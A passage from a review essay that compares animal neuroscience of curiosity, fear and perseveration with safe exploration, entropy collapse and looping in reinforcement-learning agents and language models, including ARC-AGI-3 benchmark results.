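where $T$ is the predicted threat, $h$ is the harm the mouse experiences and $\alpha$ is the speed of learning. If $T$ starts at 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, five harmless visits bring it down to 0.33 and ten bring it to 0.11. But a mouse that stays away gets no harmless visits, so its fear can last indefinitely. Akiti and colleagues compare the initial prediction to a shaping bonus, the temporary push towards novelty that Kakade and Dayan had proposed for dopamine. Here the push is away from the object.

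*Inhibitory Pedunculopontine Neurons Gate Dopamine-Mediated Motor Actions of Unsigned Valence* describes a way to weaken the retreats without destroying any cells. Whenever a mouse came within 5 cm of a new object and faced it, the researchers used light to activate inhibitory brainstem neurons that reduce dopamine release in the rear of the striatum. The mice retreated less, although they made about as many bouts of approach and retreat as the controls. With nine treated mice and only three controls, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in the number of bouts.

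Dopamine can thus encourage exploration when it acts in one part of the brain and discourage it when it acts in another. This may help explain why the mice without a dopamine transporter initially avoided new situations, although no experiment described here tests that explanation.

Other cells in the striatum also affect caution. In *Striatopallidal neurons control avoidance behavior in exploratory tasks*, stimulating a group of neurons nearer the middle of the striatum made mice avoid open areas more, and inhibiting those neurons had the opposite effect.

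### When a cue promises both sugar and a shock

In *Parallel ventral hippocampus-lateral septum pathways differentially regulate approach-avoidance conflict*, Yeates, Leavitt and colleagues (2022) came close to running the comparison in the table above. They taught rats that one pattern in a maze meant sugar, another a mild foot shock and a third nothing. Then they put the sugar and shock patterns together in one arm and the neutral pattern in another. Normal rats divided their time about equally between the two arms.

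The researchers had given some rats an engineered receptor that let a drug silence one of two pathways from the hippocampus to the septum. The hippocampus is involved in memory and anxiety, and the septum sends inhibitory signals to areas that control motivation. When the drug silenced the first pathway, rats spent far longer in the arm with both patterns and backed out of it less often. Their response to either pattern alone did not change.

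Hungry rats normally explore a new enclosure before they bite a food pellet in it. Rats with the first pathway silenced bit the pellet sooner, but in a familiar cage they were no faster than controls and ate no more. When the researchers opened a new arm in a maze the rats already knew, both groups preferred it equally. These results don't fit a stronger appetite or a stronger attraction to novelty, so the most likely explanation is weaker avoidance. Yeates and colleagues are more cautious about the maze with the combined patterns, where they say they cannot separate increased approach from reduced avoidance.

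Silencing the second pathway had a less specific effect. These rats spent more time in both arms, and in the new enclosure they took longer than controls to bite the pellet. Slow feeding in a new place is a traditional sign of anxiety, but the rats were no more anxious than controls on a raised maze. The researchers suggest that the rats were slow to feed because they kept exploring the enclosure. If they are right, removing a restraint on exploration led it to displace a useful task.

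Well-calibrated caution also has to weaken when the need is great enough. In *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict*, fruit flies could reach food only by crossing a zone that gave electric shocks. Flies starved for 24 hours spent more time in the shock zone and at the food than well-fed flies did. Starved flies did not do this when there was no food odor, so hunger alone had not made them indifferent to shocks.

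### Monkeys that mouthed what they should have feared

The best-known example of animals losing their caution is Klüver-Bucy syndrome. In the late 1930s Heinrich Klüver and Paul Bucy removed both temporal lobes from rhesus monkeys. The animals became tame, approached things monkeys normally fear, such as snakes, and picked up and mouthed almost any object within reach, edible or not.

The operation removed so much tissue that the cause of the monkeys' behaviour is unclear. The temporal lobes contain areas that monkeys need to recognise objects by sight, and Klüver and Bucy's monkeys seemed unable to do so. A monkey that cannot tell a bolt from an edible nut by looking has a good reason to put either in its mouth, and may have to do so again the next time it sees one. Some of the exploration could therefore have come from failed recognition, as with the mice that seemed not to remember a chamber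 they had visited the day before.

Later researchers concentrated on the amygdala, a cluster of cells inside the temporal lobe that helps an animal assess threats. Removing it surgically also reduced fear, but damaged nerve fibres that pass through it to other areas. In 1999 Meunier and colleagues killed the amygdala's cells with a toxin that spares those fibres. Their monkeys still showed less fear and explored objects excessively with their hands and mouths, though some of the changes were milder than after surgery. Losing the amygdala is therefore enough to cause both the fearlessness and the handling of objects, and damage to neighbouring connections probably made them worse in the earlier animals.

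### What people will risk to find out

Healthy people sometimes override their caution to satisfy their curiosity. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger* (Lau, Ozono and colleagues, 2020), participants watched videos of magic tricks and rated how much they wanted to know the solution. A wheel then showed their chance of winning a gamble, which ranged from 17% to 83%. If they accepted the gamble, they might learn the secret after the experiment if they won, but could expect an electric shock, which they had already sampled, if they lost. On other trials the prize was food, and the participants had come hungry.

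People accepted fewer gambles when a shock was more likely. At the same odds of a shock, they accepted more when they were more curious. In the first experiment, with 32 people, the pull of curiosity did not differ significantly from the pull of food.

Lau and colleagues tested whether curiosity made people underestimate the risk by asking another 29 people to estimate their odds before deciding. Curiosity about a trick had no significant effect on the estimates, and the data favoured a model without such an effect by about 175 to 1. The participants apparently saw the danger accurately and accepted it. In brain scans of 61 more people, half of whom gambled for answers to trivia questions, accepting gambles for knowledge and for food went with increased activity in overlapping parts of the striatum.

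The shocks were calibrated to each person and did no lasting harm, so the experiment is only weak evidence of what people would do in real danger. It does show that enough curiosity can outweigh a threat.

Sometimes people are curious about the painful thing itself. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* describes people left with their thoughts and a device that could give them four kinds of shock. Most of those who used it tried all four, and many said afterwards that they had been curious. In a second study, participants sampled every intensity beforehand, and fewer of them went on to shock themselves. Sampling may have satisfied some of their curiosity, although the two studies may also have differed in other ways.

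### A limit that curiosity cannot buy out

Engineers call the corresponding problem safe exploration. An agent has to try unfamiliar actions in order to learn, but some of them could wreck the robot or hurt someone. The usual approach keeps danger out of the reward and gives it a separate number, the cost. The agent then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

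where $J_r$ is the expected total reward, $J_c$ the expected total cost and $d$ the cost limit. The constraint on the bonus weight described earlier limited how much task reward an agent could lose, whereas this one limits how much harm it may do.

A penalty subtracted from the reward gives less protection than a limit on expected harm. Suppose a safe route is worth 4, and a risky one is worth 10 but causes one collision. With a penalty of 10 per collision, the risky route is worth 0 and the agent avoids it. If an exploration bonus raises the risky route's value by 20, the agent always takes it. Under a limit of 0.25 expected collisions per trip, the agent can take the risky route at most a quarter of the time, however large the bonus is. In Lau and colleagues' experiment, people treated shocks more like the penalty than like the limit.

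Agents often break the limit while learning to respect it. Many methods penalize harm with a weight that rises after the agent has exceeded the limit, so the correction comes after some of the harm. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks, measures the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the limit. A method called P3O learned faster than two other methods on five of eight tasks, but it had the largest overshoot on seven. When it trained a simulated humanoid to move under a speed limit, the average overshoot was larger than the limit itself.

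Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, trace many violations to a bias in how agents estimate cost. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. An agent that picks the lower estimate will find at least one 8 three times out of four. The estimate it acts on is therefore

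$$0.75 \times 8 + 0.25 \times 12 = 9$$

on average, which is too low. Noise makes some dangerous actions look safe, and those are the ones the agent picks.

Their remedy is a memory of states in which the agent has recently incurred a cost. A new state $s$ carries an extra, intrinsic cost that depends on its resemblance to the ten most similar states in the memory:

$$c_{\text{intrinsic}}(s) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} K(s, s_i)}.$$

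The similarity $K$ is 1 for an identical state and close to 0 for a very different one. Before rescaling, the extra cost is therefore about 3.2 if the state matches all ten and almost zero if it resembles none. Unlike a count-based novelty bonus, which falls as a state becomes more familiar, this cost rises as a state looks more like past trouble.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. In the four tasks where a robot had to run without speeding, the average cost stayed under the limit throughout training. In the other four, which involved steering around hazards or staying within boundaries, the method reduced violations and earned about as much reward as competing methods, or more. Making the agent generally cautious, by replacing the memory with a fixed extra cost, worked less well than having it remember where the danger was, and a fixed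 cost of 5 led to more violations than a fixed cost of 3. But the memory only helps the agent avoid dangers like those it has already met.

### Agents that are wary of the unknown

An agent can instead treat ignorance as a danger in its own right. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, train several models to predict what will happen next and use their disagreement, $\sigma$, as a measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. The same number then enters the agent's calculations twice:

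$$\text{reward} + \lambda_{\text{explore}} \, \sigma \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{cost} + \lambda_{\text{caution}} \, \sigma.$$

Unfamiliarity attracts the agent through the first sum and restrains it through the second, much as Greenberg and Mettke-Hofmann proposed for birds. The two weights are separate, so a designer can strengthen curiosity without weakening caution.

The method, called SOOPER, also needs a cautious policy that is already known to be safe. Before each action, the agent adds the cost it has incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if it takes the action and then behaves cautiously. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. Suppose the limit is 25, the agent has incurred 15, and it expects a further 6, plus 5 for unfamiliarity. The total is 26, so the agent isn't allowed to try the action. Once experience has reduced the amount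 added for unfamiliarity to 2, the total is 23 and the agent can try it.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this rule keeps the agent within its expected cost limit in every episode, provided that the cautious policy is safe and the models' uncertainty estimates are correct. The proof holds for an exploration bonus of any size, but the size still affects performance. In a pole-balancing task, both very small and very large bonuses reduced the reward the agent collected while learning.

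They also tested the method on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five repetitions, the method earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy it started with, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, give a driving agent two signals that they call fear and curiosity. Fear combines the predicted chance of a safety violation with the agent's uncertainty. Curiosity is the agent's error in predicting what happens next. Many other agents are rewarded for this error, but here it lowers the fear threshold at which an expert takes over, so the signal works like neophobia. For example, if the threshold is 0.8 on a familiar road and 0.4 on a very strange one, an agent with a fear of 0.6 keeps driving on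 the first and hands over control on the second.

Novelty cannot replace a measure of danger, because a dangerous place can become familiar. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports runs in which a simulated racing agent used a novelty score in place of its usual danger score from a vision model. Every run ended over the cost limit. The novelty score stayed so small throughout training that it had little effect on the agent. A rescaled score might have done better, but it would still have shrunk with repeated visits to the same hazard.

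### Fears that come with the animal

Animals and trained agents differ in where their sense of danger comes from. Mice don't have to learn to run for shelter when a dark shape grows larger overhead, as a diving hawk would. *Dopaminergic encoding of future defensive actions in the mouse nucleus accumbens* found that dopamine release in part of the striatum when the shape appeared predicted how soon and how vigorously a mouse would flee. Silencing the dopamine supply at that moment prevented the escape. Pain is another penalty signal that animals have without anyone designing it.

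An artificial agent starts with neither, so its designers have to supply them. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) gives a walking robot a safe region, defined by how far its posture is from normal standing, and a separate controller that takes over outside the region and tries to steady the robot. In simulations with three robot bodies, robots trained this way fell 255, 43 and 21 times less often during training than robots trained by a standard method, and their final reward was at least as high. But the protection depends on the controller, and 8.7% of its interventions on the four-legged body called Ant still ended in a fall.

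The cautious policy in SOOPER also works partly like inherited fear, since the agent has it before entering the real environment. It protects only against harms that the designers included in the cost function. For the racing car, these were hitting the tyres and leaving the track area. If someone left a camera on the track and the car's sensors could detect it, the car might hold back at first because it could not predict what would happen in a collision. Once it had learned exactly how a camera slides when struck, it would have no remaining reason to avoid the camera.

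## Switching between persisting, exploring and giving up

Satiety and fear suppress particular drives. An animal that is neither full nor frightened still has to decide when to stop what it is doing, and whether to try something else or give up. In mice, a small structure in the brainstem strongly influences both decisions.

### Three states in a box of new objects

Ahmadlou, Shirazi and colleagues (2025), in *A subcortical switchboard for perseverative, exploratory and disengaged states*, put mice in a box with 20 small, unfamiliar objects for two minutes. They labelled each moment of the videos as approaching, sniffing, biting or carrying an object, leaving it, walking or sitting. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, in which an animal is always in one of a few states, each state makes some acts more likely than others, and the animal moves between states with fixed probabilities.

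In the state the researchers called perseverative, mice handled one or a few objects for a long time. In the exploratory state they moved quickly from object to object without picking any up, and in the disengaged state they ignored the objects. Normal mice spent roughly equal time in each state. The researchers chose a model with three states because they expected these three, but a model with four also produced the first two and split the disengaged state in two.

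The structure is the median raphe nucleus. About 60% of its neurons release GABA, which inhibits other cells. About 25% release glutamate, which excites them, and 5 to 10% release serotonin. Ahmadlou and colleagues used light to silence or activate one type at a time.

| Neurons | Effect of silencing them | Effect of activating them |
|---|---|---|
| GABA | Mice persist with one object | Mice handle each object for less time |
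| Glutamate | No clear change | Mice explore |
| Serotonin | Mice disengage | No clear change |

Mice spent almost the whole two minutes in the perseverative state when the GABA neurons were silenced. Two seconds of silencing was enough to make a mouse keep hold of an object. In untreated mice, the same neurons became less active whenever the animal settled on one object.

Chewing a new object for a minute doesn't count as perseveration here, because the object had never provided a reward. A T-shaped maze was a better test. Hungry mice learned that one arm always held food, and the researchers then moved the food to the other arm. Normal mice began to try that arm, but mice with silenced GABA neurons kept going to the empty one more often.

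The same manipulation helped in a task with three water spouts whose chances of giving a reward changed every 25 to 35 trials. The researchers silenced the neurons once a mouse had chosen the new best spout three times in a row, and stopped when the chances changed again. While the neurons were silenced, the mice strongly preferred the best spout and stopped sampling the others. Persisting was efficient while conditions stayed the same, but mice that persisted after a change got less food.

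### Why the mice persisted

Mice with silenced GABA neurons may have persisted because whatever they were doing felt rewarding. When mice could poke their noses into two holes, one of which triggered the silencing, they kept returning to that one. Silencing also overcame their strong aversion to an object coated with a component of fox urine. Normal mice approached the object only a few times, often fled, and never picked it up. Mice with silenced neurons approached it more, did not flee, and sometimes bit or carried it.

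An extra reward for the current activity could cause perseveration even in an animal that notices every missing pellet. Suppose the old arm starts with a value of 1 and loses a fifth of its remaining value at each empty visit, and checking the other arm is worth 0.2. The animal leaves after eight empty visits. If persisting earns an extra 0.1, it leaves after 11. If the extra reward is 0.2 or more, it never leaves, even once it correctly estimates that the old arm has almost no food.

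Ending persistence did not by itself make mice explore. Thirsty mice learned to poke a hole in one wall and then collect water at the opposite wall. They had five minutes to learn that two other holes did nothing. When the researchers briefly activated the glutamate neurons as a mouse neared the correct hole, it went to the useless holes instead. Activating the GABA neurons did not have this effect. In the T-maze, activating either type had sent mice into the arm without food, but a mouse that stops persisting there has only one other arm to enter.

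Ahmadlou and colleagues leave open whether this exploration was directed at something or random. The mice had already had a chance to learn that the extra holes were useless, so they were less likely to be searching for information. The glutamate neurons can start exploration but are not necessary for it, since mice explored normally when these neurons were silenced.

Silencing the serotonin neurons made thirsty mice complete fewer trials for water. In untreated mice, these neurons responded strongly the first time a mouse handled a new object but not later, much as interest fades with familiarity.

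### Signals that reach the switch

The lateral hypothalamus, part of the region where Olds's rats had pressed most persistently for current, sends fibres to the median raphe that inhibit its GABA neurons. Activating these fibres made mice persist both with objects and with the empty arm of the maze. Silencing them had the opposite effect. Mice dropped objects sooner, and trained mice entered the arm without food more often.

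The lateral habenula, which responds to outcomes worse than expected, makes the animal more likely to give up. Its fibres suppress the serotonin neurons' response to new objects, probably by exciting some of the GABA neurons. Activating these fibres made mice disengage from objects and complete fewer trials for water. After four days of repeated activation, mice also showed a weaker preference for sugar water over plain water.

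Activating the habenula's fibres made mice stop rather than explore, and silencing them did not change the time spent in any of the three states. These experiments therefore do not show that the habenula signals a failure and the raphe then makes the animal look elsewhere. It is still unknown what normally activates the glutamate neurons, the part of the switch that matters most for replacing a failed strategy.

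The neighbouring dorsal raphe, another major source of serotonin, seems to help monkeys adjust their effort. Priestley, Chiew and colleagues (2025), in *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys*, found distinctive activity there when the monkeys' motivation fell from high to low as rewards became scarce. Disrupting the region made the monkeys less sensitive to how much reward was available.

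*Should I stay or should I go?* (2025), from the institute where the mouse study took place, suggests that faulty firing in the median raphe might contribute to repetitive behaviour in obsessive-compulsive disorder and to lack of motivation in depression. The mouse study did not test either disorder, and most of its groups had 4 to 10 mice.

### Older evidence on perseveration

Researchers usually measure perseveration with reversal learning. An animal learns that picture A brings a reward and picture B does not, and then the two swap. *A dimensional approach to modeling symptoms of neuropsychiatric disorders in the marmoset* describes marmosets that kept choosing the old picture after damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. Removing serotonin from this area also impaired reversal learning, as did removing dopamine from the medial caudate, part of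 the striatum.

The effect of losing serotonin depends on the brain region. *Serotonergic Innervations of the Orbitofrontal and Medial-prefrontal Cortices* reports that losing it from the orbitofrontal cortex impaired rats' reversal learning but not their original learning. Rats that lost it from the medial prefrontal cortex responded more slowly, but their reversal learning was not impaired.

This result need not conflict with the median raphe study, where silencing serotonin neurons made mice give up instead of persist. The two raphe nuclei send serotonin to different parts of the brain, and two minutes of silencing is very different from permanent loss. Neither result supports a general rule that less serotonin means more persistence.

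A slow reversal can also have more than one cause. *Prefrontal serotonin depletion delays reversal learning and increases theta synchronization* suggests that rats without prefrontal serotonin may fail to suppress the old response or may be unable to learn the new rule. Marmosets that lost orbitofrontal serotonin could still stop responding when a choice simply stopped being rewarded. A general inability to suppress old responses should have impaired this too.

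The evidence in people is weaker. *Serotonin depletion impairs both Pavlovian and instrumental reversal learning in healthy humans* reports that a diet that temporarily lowers serotonin impaired reversal learning in two experiments, most consistently at the second reversal. Earlier studies with this diet had struggled to find perseveration, possibly because the diet lowers serotonin only mildly.

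High doses of stimulant drugs make an animal repeat a movement, unlike the marmoset, which repeats a choice that used to be rewarded. A low dose of amphetamine makes a rat run about more, while a high dose makes it sniff, lick or gnaw in one place for long periods. In 1975 Melvin Lyon and Trevor Robbins proposed that as the dose rises, the animal performs fewer kinds of act at a higher rate.

### Fish that stop when swimming has no effect

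Larval zebrafish swim to hold their position when the scene around them drifts. In *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025) held fish in gel with their tails free and projected moving stripes beneath them. At first, each tail movement shifted the stripes as if the fish had swum forward. Then the researchers changed the setup so that swimming no longer affected the stripes. The fish swam harder, with struggling movements, and then stopped for tens of seconds.

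Neurons that release noradrenaline, the chemical that Yu and Dayan linked to unexpected uncertainty, drive both responses. A fast pathway excites swimming, and a slower one runs through astroglia, which are non-neuronal cells. Noradrenaline raises calcium in the astroglia, which then release ATP. Enzymes convert the ATP to adenosine, which activates neurons that suppress swimming. Caffeine blocks adenosine receptors, and fish given it struggled as often as before but were less likely to stop.

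*From Synapses to Circuits, Astrocytes Regulate Behavior* describes the calcium as a failure signal that builds up with each unsuccessful attempt. Lim, Wei and colleagues, in *Astrocyte-induced internal state transitions reshape brainwide sensory, integrative, and motor computations*, found that the rise in calcium was necessary and sufficient for the passive state. During that state, a fish had to see more movement before it would swim again.

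A leaky count captures the general idea, although neither team fitted this particular one:

$$F \leftarrow 0.9\,F + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the attempt had no effect} \\ 0 & \text{if it worked.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the fish stops when $F$ reaches 5. If every attempt fails, the fish stops on the seventh attempt. If only one in five fails, $F$ stays around 2 and the fish keeps swimming. The leak lets the fish tolerate occasional failures, and a pause gives $F$ time to drain before the fish tries again.

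The fish detects that its actions have no effect, which is different from detecting that they bring no reward. A mouse that enters an empty maze arm has moved as it intended, so this kind of detector would not help it. The fish also responds by resting instead of looking for another way to move.

### When training narrows a policy too soon

The closest thing to perseveration in artificial agents often starts during training. Entropy measures how spread out an agent's choices are. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the formula for language models, where each action is the next token. In general form it is

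$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two actions has an entropy of 0.69, and a certain choice has zero. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) uses the term entropy collapse for a rapid fall during training. The fall does harm when it comes before the agent has found the better options.

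Suppose action A always earns 0.5, while action B earns 1 on seven tries in ten and nothing on the rest, for an average of 0.7. B is better, but an agent whose first few tries of B happen to fail will learn to choose A. If $p$ is its probability of choosing B, and a single adjustable number controls that probability in the usual way, the average push that training gives towards B is

$$p(1-p)(0.7 - 0.5).$$

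| Probability of B | Entropy | Chance of trying B at least once in 16 attempts | Average push towards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | Over 99.9% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 81% | 0.018 |
| 1% | 0.056 | 15% | 0.002 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 1.6% | 0.0002 |

The advantage of B is the same in every row, but the agent learns about it 250 times more slowly in the last row than in the first. The training method described earlier scores each attempt against the others in its group. If all 16 attempts in a group choose A, none does better than the rest, and the model learns nothing from them.

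The same arithmetic leads to perseveration after a reversal, where the agent keeps choosing the option that used to be rewarded. If A is no longer rewarded, an agent that chose it 99% of the time needs about eight times as much training to return to an even split as one that chose it 90% of the time.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model trained to search for information that stopped exploring as its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) describes a run in which the model had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps, and its test score levelled off at around the same point.

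Some loss of entropy is what learning should produce, since an agent that has found the best action ought to choose it. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites earlier work that found a regular trade between the two, of the form

$$R = b - a\,e^{H},$$

where $R$ is performance and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted to a model. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of $b - a$ when none is left. A designer therefore cannot tell from low entropy alone whether an agent has found a good policy or got stuck on a poor one.

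### Greedy models and agents in loops

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied how language models choose in simple games, including noughts and crosses and a choice between levers with unknown rewards. They identified three faults. The first is greediness, where a model settles on the best option it has found so far without trying the others. The second is frequency bias, where it repeats whichever action appears most often in the record, even if that action earned poor rewards. The third is a gap between knowing and doing, where it fails to act on what it knows.

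Frequency bias is the failure most like perseveration, though its cause may be different. A model trained to continue text could repeat an action because that action appears often in the record, much as it would continue a repeated phrase, without overestimating the action's reward.

Reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning increased exploration and narrowed the gap between knowing what to do and doing it. This is compatible with the evidence on entropy collapse because a policy can explore even when its entropy is low. For example, a policy that tries each lever once in a fixed order and then keeps pulling the best one explores every option, but has zero entropy because its next choice is always certain. Training can teach such a routine if it earns the agent more reward.

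In longer tasks, agents can get stuck in loops. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text commands. One agent repeated an impossible command until it ran out of steps, getting the same error message each time. Another went back and forth between a fridge and a microwave.

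Their method, from October 2026, penalises any step whose observation the agent has already seen in that episode:

$$r_{\text{intrinsic}} = \begin{cases} -\gamma & \text{if the new observation is already in memory} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with $\gamma$ set to 1/40 of the reward for success. Twelve repeats therefore cost 0.3 of a success. A step that reveals something new earns nothing extra, so unlike an agent with an ordinary novelty bonus, this one cannot profit from endless sightseeing. Because ALFWorld tends to return the same message for every impossible command, the penalty also covers a second failed command that differs from the first.

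Dupty and colleagues trained two agents for 100 steps, varying only the penalty, and tested both on 128 tasks in rooms the agents had not seen.

| Measure in unseen rooms | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeated an earlier observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Visits to a place already visited | 68.7% | 42.3% |
| Tasks in which the agent saw the object it needed | 64.8% | 85.9% |
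| Valid command right after an impossible one | 50.8% | 64.2% |

After 300 steps of training, the full version completed 94.5% of tasks in unseen rooms, compared with 82.8% for a strong rival method. Repetitive actions made up 11.5% of its steps in ALFWorld, against 45.3% for the rival. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the share fell only from 43.3% to 40.8%, yet the new method still beat the rival's published score. Fewer repeats therefore cannot fully explain its success there.

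The penalty applies only if the text of a new observation exactly matches that of an old one. If every message included the time of day, no observation would repeat and the penalty would never apply, which is another form of the noisy TV problem. The penalty could also discourage useful waiting, such as checking twice whether a kettle has boiled.

### How far exploration has improved

The looping agents used a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a benchmark that shows how the largest models explore. Its games are played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, with a handful of actions and no instructions or stated goal. Agents score higher when they need fewer actions compared with people. The designers checked that random play could not complete any level after the first, even in a million steps, so luck is little help. In March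 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored below 1%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and found opposite faults in the two models, with Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18% and GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43%. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, which resembles perseveration. In one game it cleared the first level with a mistaken idea of what clicking did, kept that idea in the second level and never recovered. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept producing new theories without using any of them, much like the mice that went from object to object without picking one up. It noticed that one game involved mirror images, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

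Part of the trouble was memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the standard test software discarded a model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew long. When the company kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. A model that has to work out the game afresh at each move can seem to control its exploration badly when the problem is its memory, as may have been true of the mice if they forgot a chamber overnight.

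In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used software that has a model write its theory of a game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan with it. The model can then see when its theory is wrong instead of carrying the mistake from level to level. With this software, existing models reached about 99% on the public games without further training.

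By the autumn, models were doing well under the standard conditions too. In the summer, The Decoder had reported a score of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, also with adapted software.

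The leading models can therefore explore unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people, or more so, provided they can remember what they have learned. In this setting, they do not show the greedy behaviour seen in 2025 or the loops of small agents. But the games are a favourable setting for exploration. The screen changes only when the player acts, so there is no endless noise to watch, and every level has a solution, so the player never needs to recognise a hopeless one.

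### Which remedies respond to failure

The most common remedy for entropy collapse adds a reward for entropy. If an agent maximises average reward plus $\alpha H$, its best policy follows the temperature formula given earlier, with $\alpha$ as the temperature. In the two-action example with $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent settles on choosing B 88% of the time and A, the worse action, 12% of the time, however long it trains. The same bonus that keeps the agent trying B early in training also keeps it trying A after B has proved better. An action's failures change how often the agent chooses it only indirectly, after training has lowered that action's value.

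An entropy bonus can still help. In two early runs reported in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), the larger of two entropy terms did more to prevent collapse and gave better test results. In the comparison from *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, however, an ordinary entropy bonus made entropy swing wildly after about 175 steps, and the score stalled, as it did without a bonus. The score kept improving with a method that held entropy steady.

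Schmied and colleagues also tested an even cruder method, replacing some choices with random ones. Suppose an agent acts at random 10% of the time, has seven possible actions, and can escape a loop only by taking five particular actions in a row that it would never choose otherwise. Its chance of escaping on a given try is $(0.1/7)^5$, or about one in 1.7 billion.

*Long-MDR* (2026), a method for training research agents, adds randomness only when entropy keeps falling after the reward has stopped rising, which it treats as a sign of collapse. It then restores a version of the agent saved before the collapse and resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. The plateau shows when the agent is stuck but not which behavior is responsible, so the remedy makes all of the agent's choices more varied. The method would also intervene unnecessarily on an agent that had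 reached the best possible score, where falling entropy and a flat reward are desirable.

| Mechanism | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus, random actions | Nothing; always active | More varied choices everywhere |
| Rollback in *Long-MDR* | Falling entropy with stalled reward | An earlier policy and more varied choices |
| Penalty of Dupty and colleagues | An observation the agent has already seen | Training discourages the step that led to it |
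| Zebrafish astroglia | Swimming that has no effect | Harder swimming, then a pause |
| Mouse median raphe | Good or bad value for persisting and giving up; unknown for exploring | Persistence, disengagement or exploration |

The repetition penalty is the most specific of the artificial remedies because it singles out the step from which the agent learned nothing. But it applies only during training. After training, the agent has to recognise a repeat from its own record, whereas the zebrafish's failure signal builds up as the fish swims.

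None of these artificial methods gives the agent a way to stop. When Dupty and colleagues' agents failed, they no longer repeated themselves but kept exploring until they ran out of steps. A designer could add an action that ends the episode, mix impossible tasks into training and give a small penalty for each step. If the penalty were too large, the agent would also abandon tasks it could have solved, like the thirsty mice that stopped collecting water when their serotonin neurons stopped firing.

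## When objects take over behaviour

A toad will snap at a moving black bar that is shaped like a worm. *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes such a bar as a releaser, a simple stimulus that sets off an instinctive action. The response makes sense where most worm-shaped things are worms. Hunger and experience normally adjust the response, which would otherwise be stimulus-bound.

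### Eating, drinking or gnawing

A current in the lateral hypothalamus can make a well-fed rat start eating within seconds, and the rat usually stops when the current does. The psychologist Neal Miller thought the current made the rat hungry. *Electrically elicited behavior in the rat* (Chisholm, 1971) reviews the evidence for Miller's view. When stimulated, rats that were full but slightly thirsty left a drinking tube to perform a response they had learned for getting food. Stimulated rats consumed less if the experimenter added bitter quinine, and the more they had already eaten, the stronger the current had to be to make them eat.

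Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski (1968), in *Modification of motivated behavior elicited by electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus*, challenged this view. They put food pellets, a water bottle and a wooden wedge in the test chamber, and found that stimulation consistently made a given rat do just one of eating, drinking or gnawing. Then they removed the object the rat had been using, without changing the electrode or the current. After more stimulation, the rat used one of the other objects just as consistently. According to Urstadt and Berridge (2020), in *Optogenetic mapping of feeding and self-stimulation within the lateral hypothalamus*, rats that had switched from eating to drinking kept drinking even when the food was put back. A hungry rat would have returned to the food.

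*Reexamination of the role of the hypothalamus in motivation* (Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski, 1970) argues that the hypothalamus is less neatly divided into hunger and thirst areas than most people assumed. It proposes that the current creates a general readiness to act, and the rat makes whichever response is strongest in that setting. Stimulation could also make rats preen their tails or shuffle food about, and Miller's account would need a separate drive for each. But Chisholm objects that "strongest response" is circular if the only evidence of a response's strength is that stimulation produces it.

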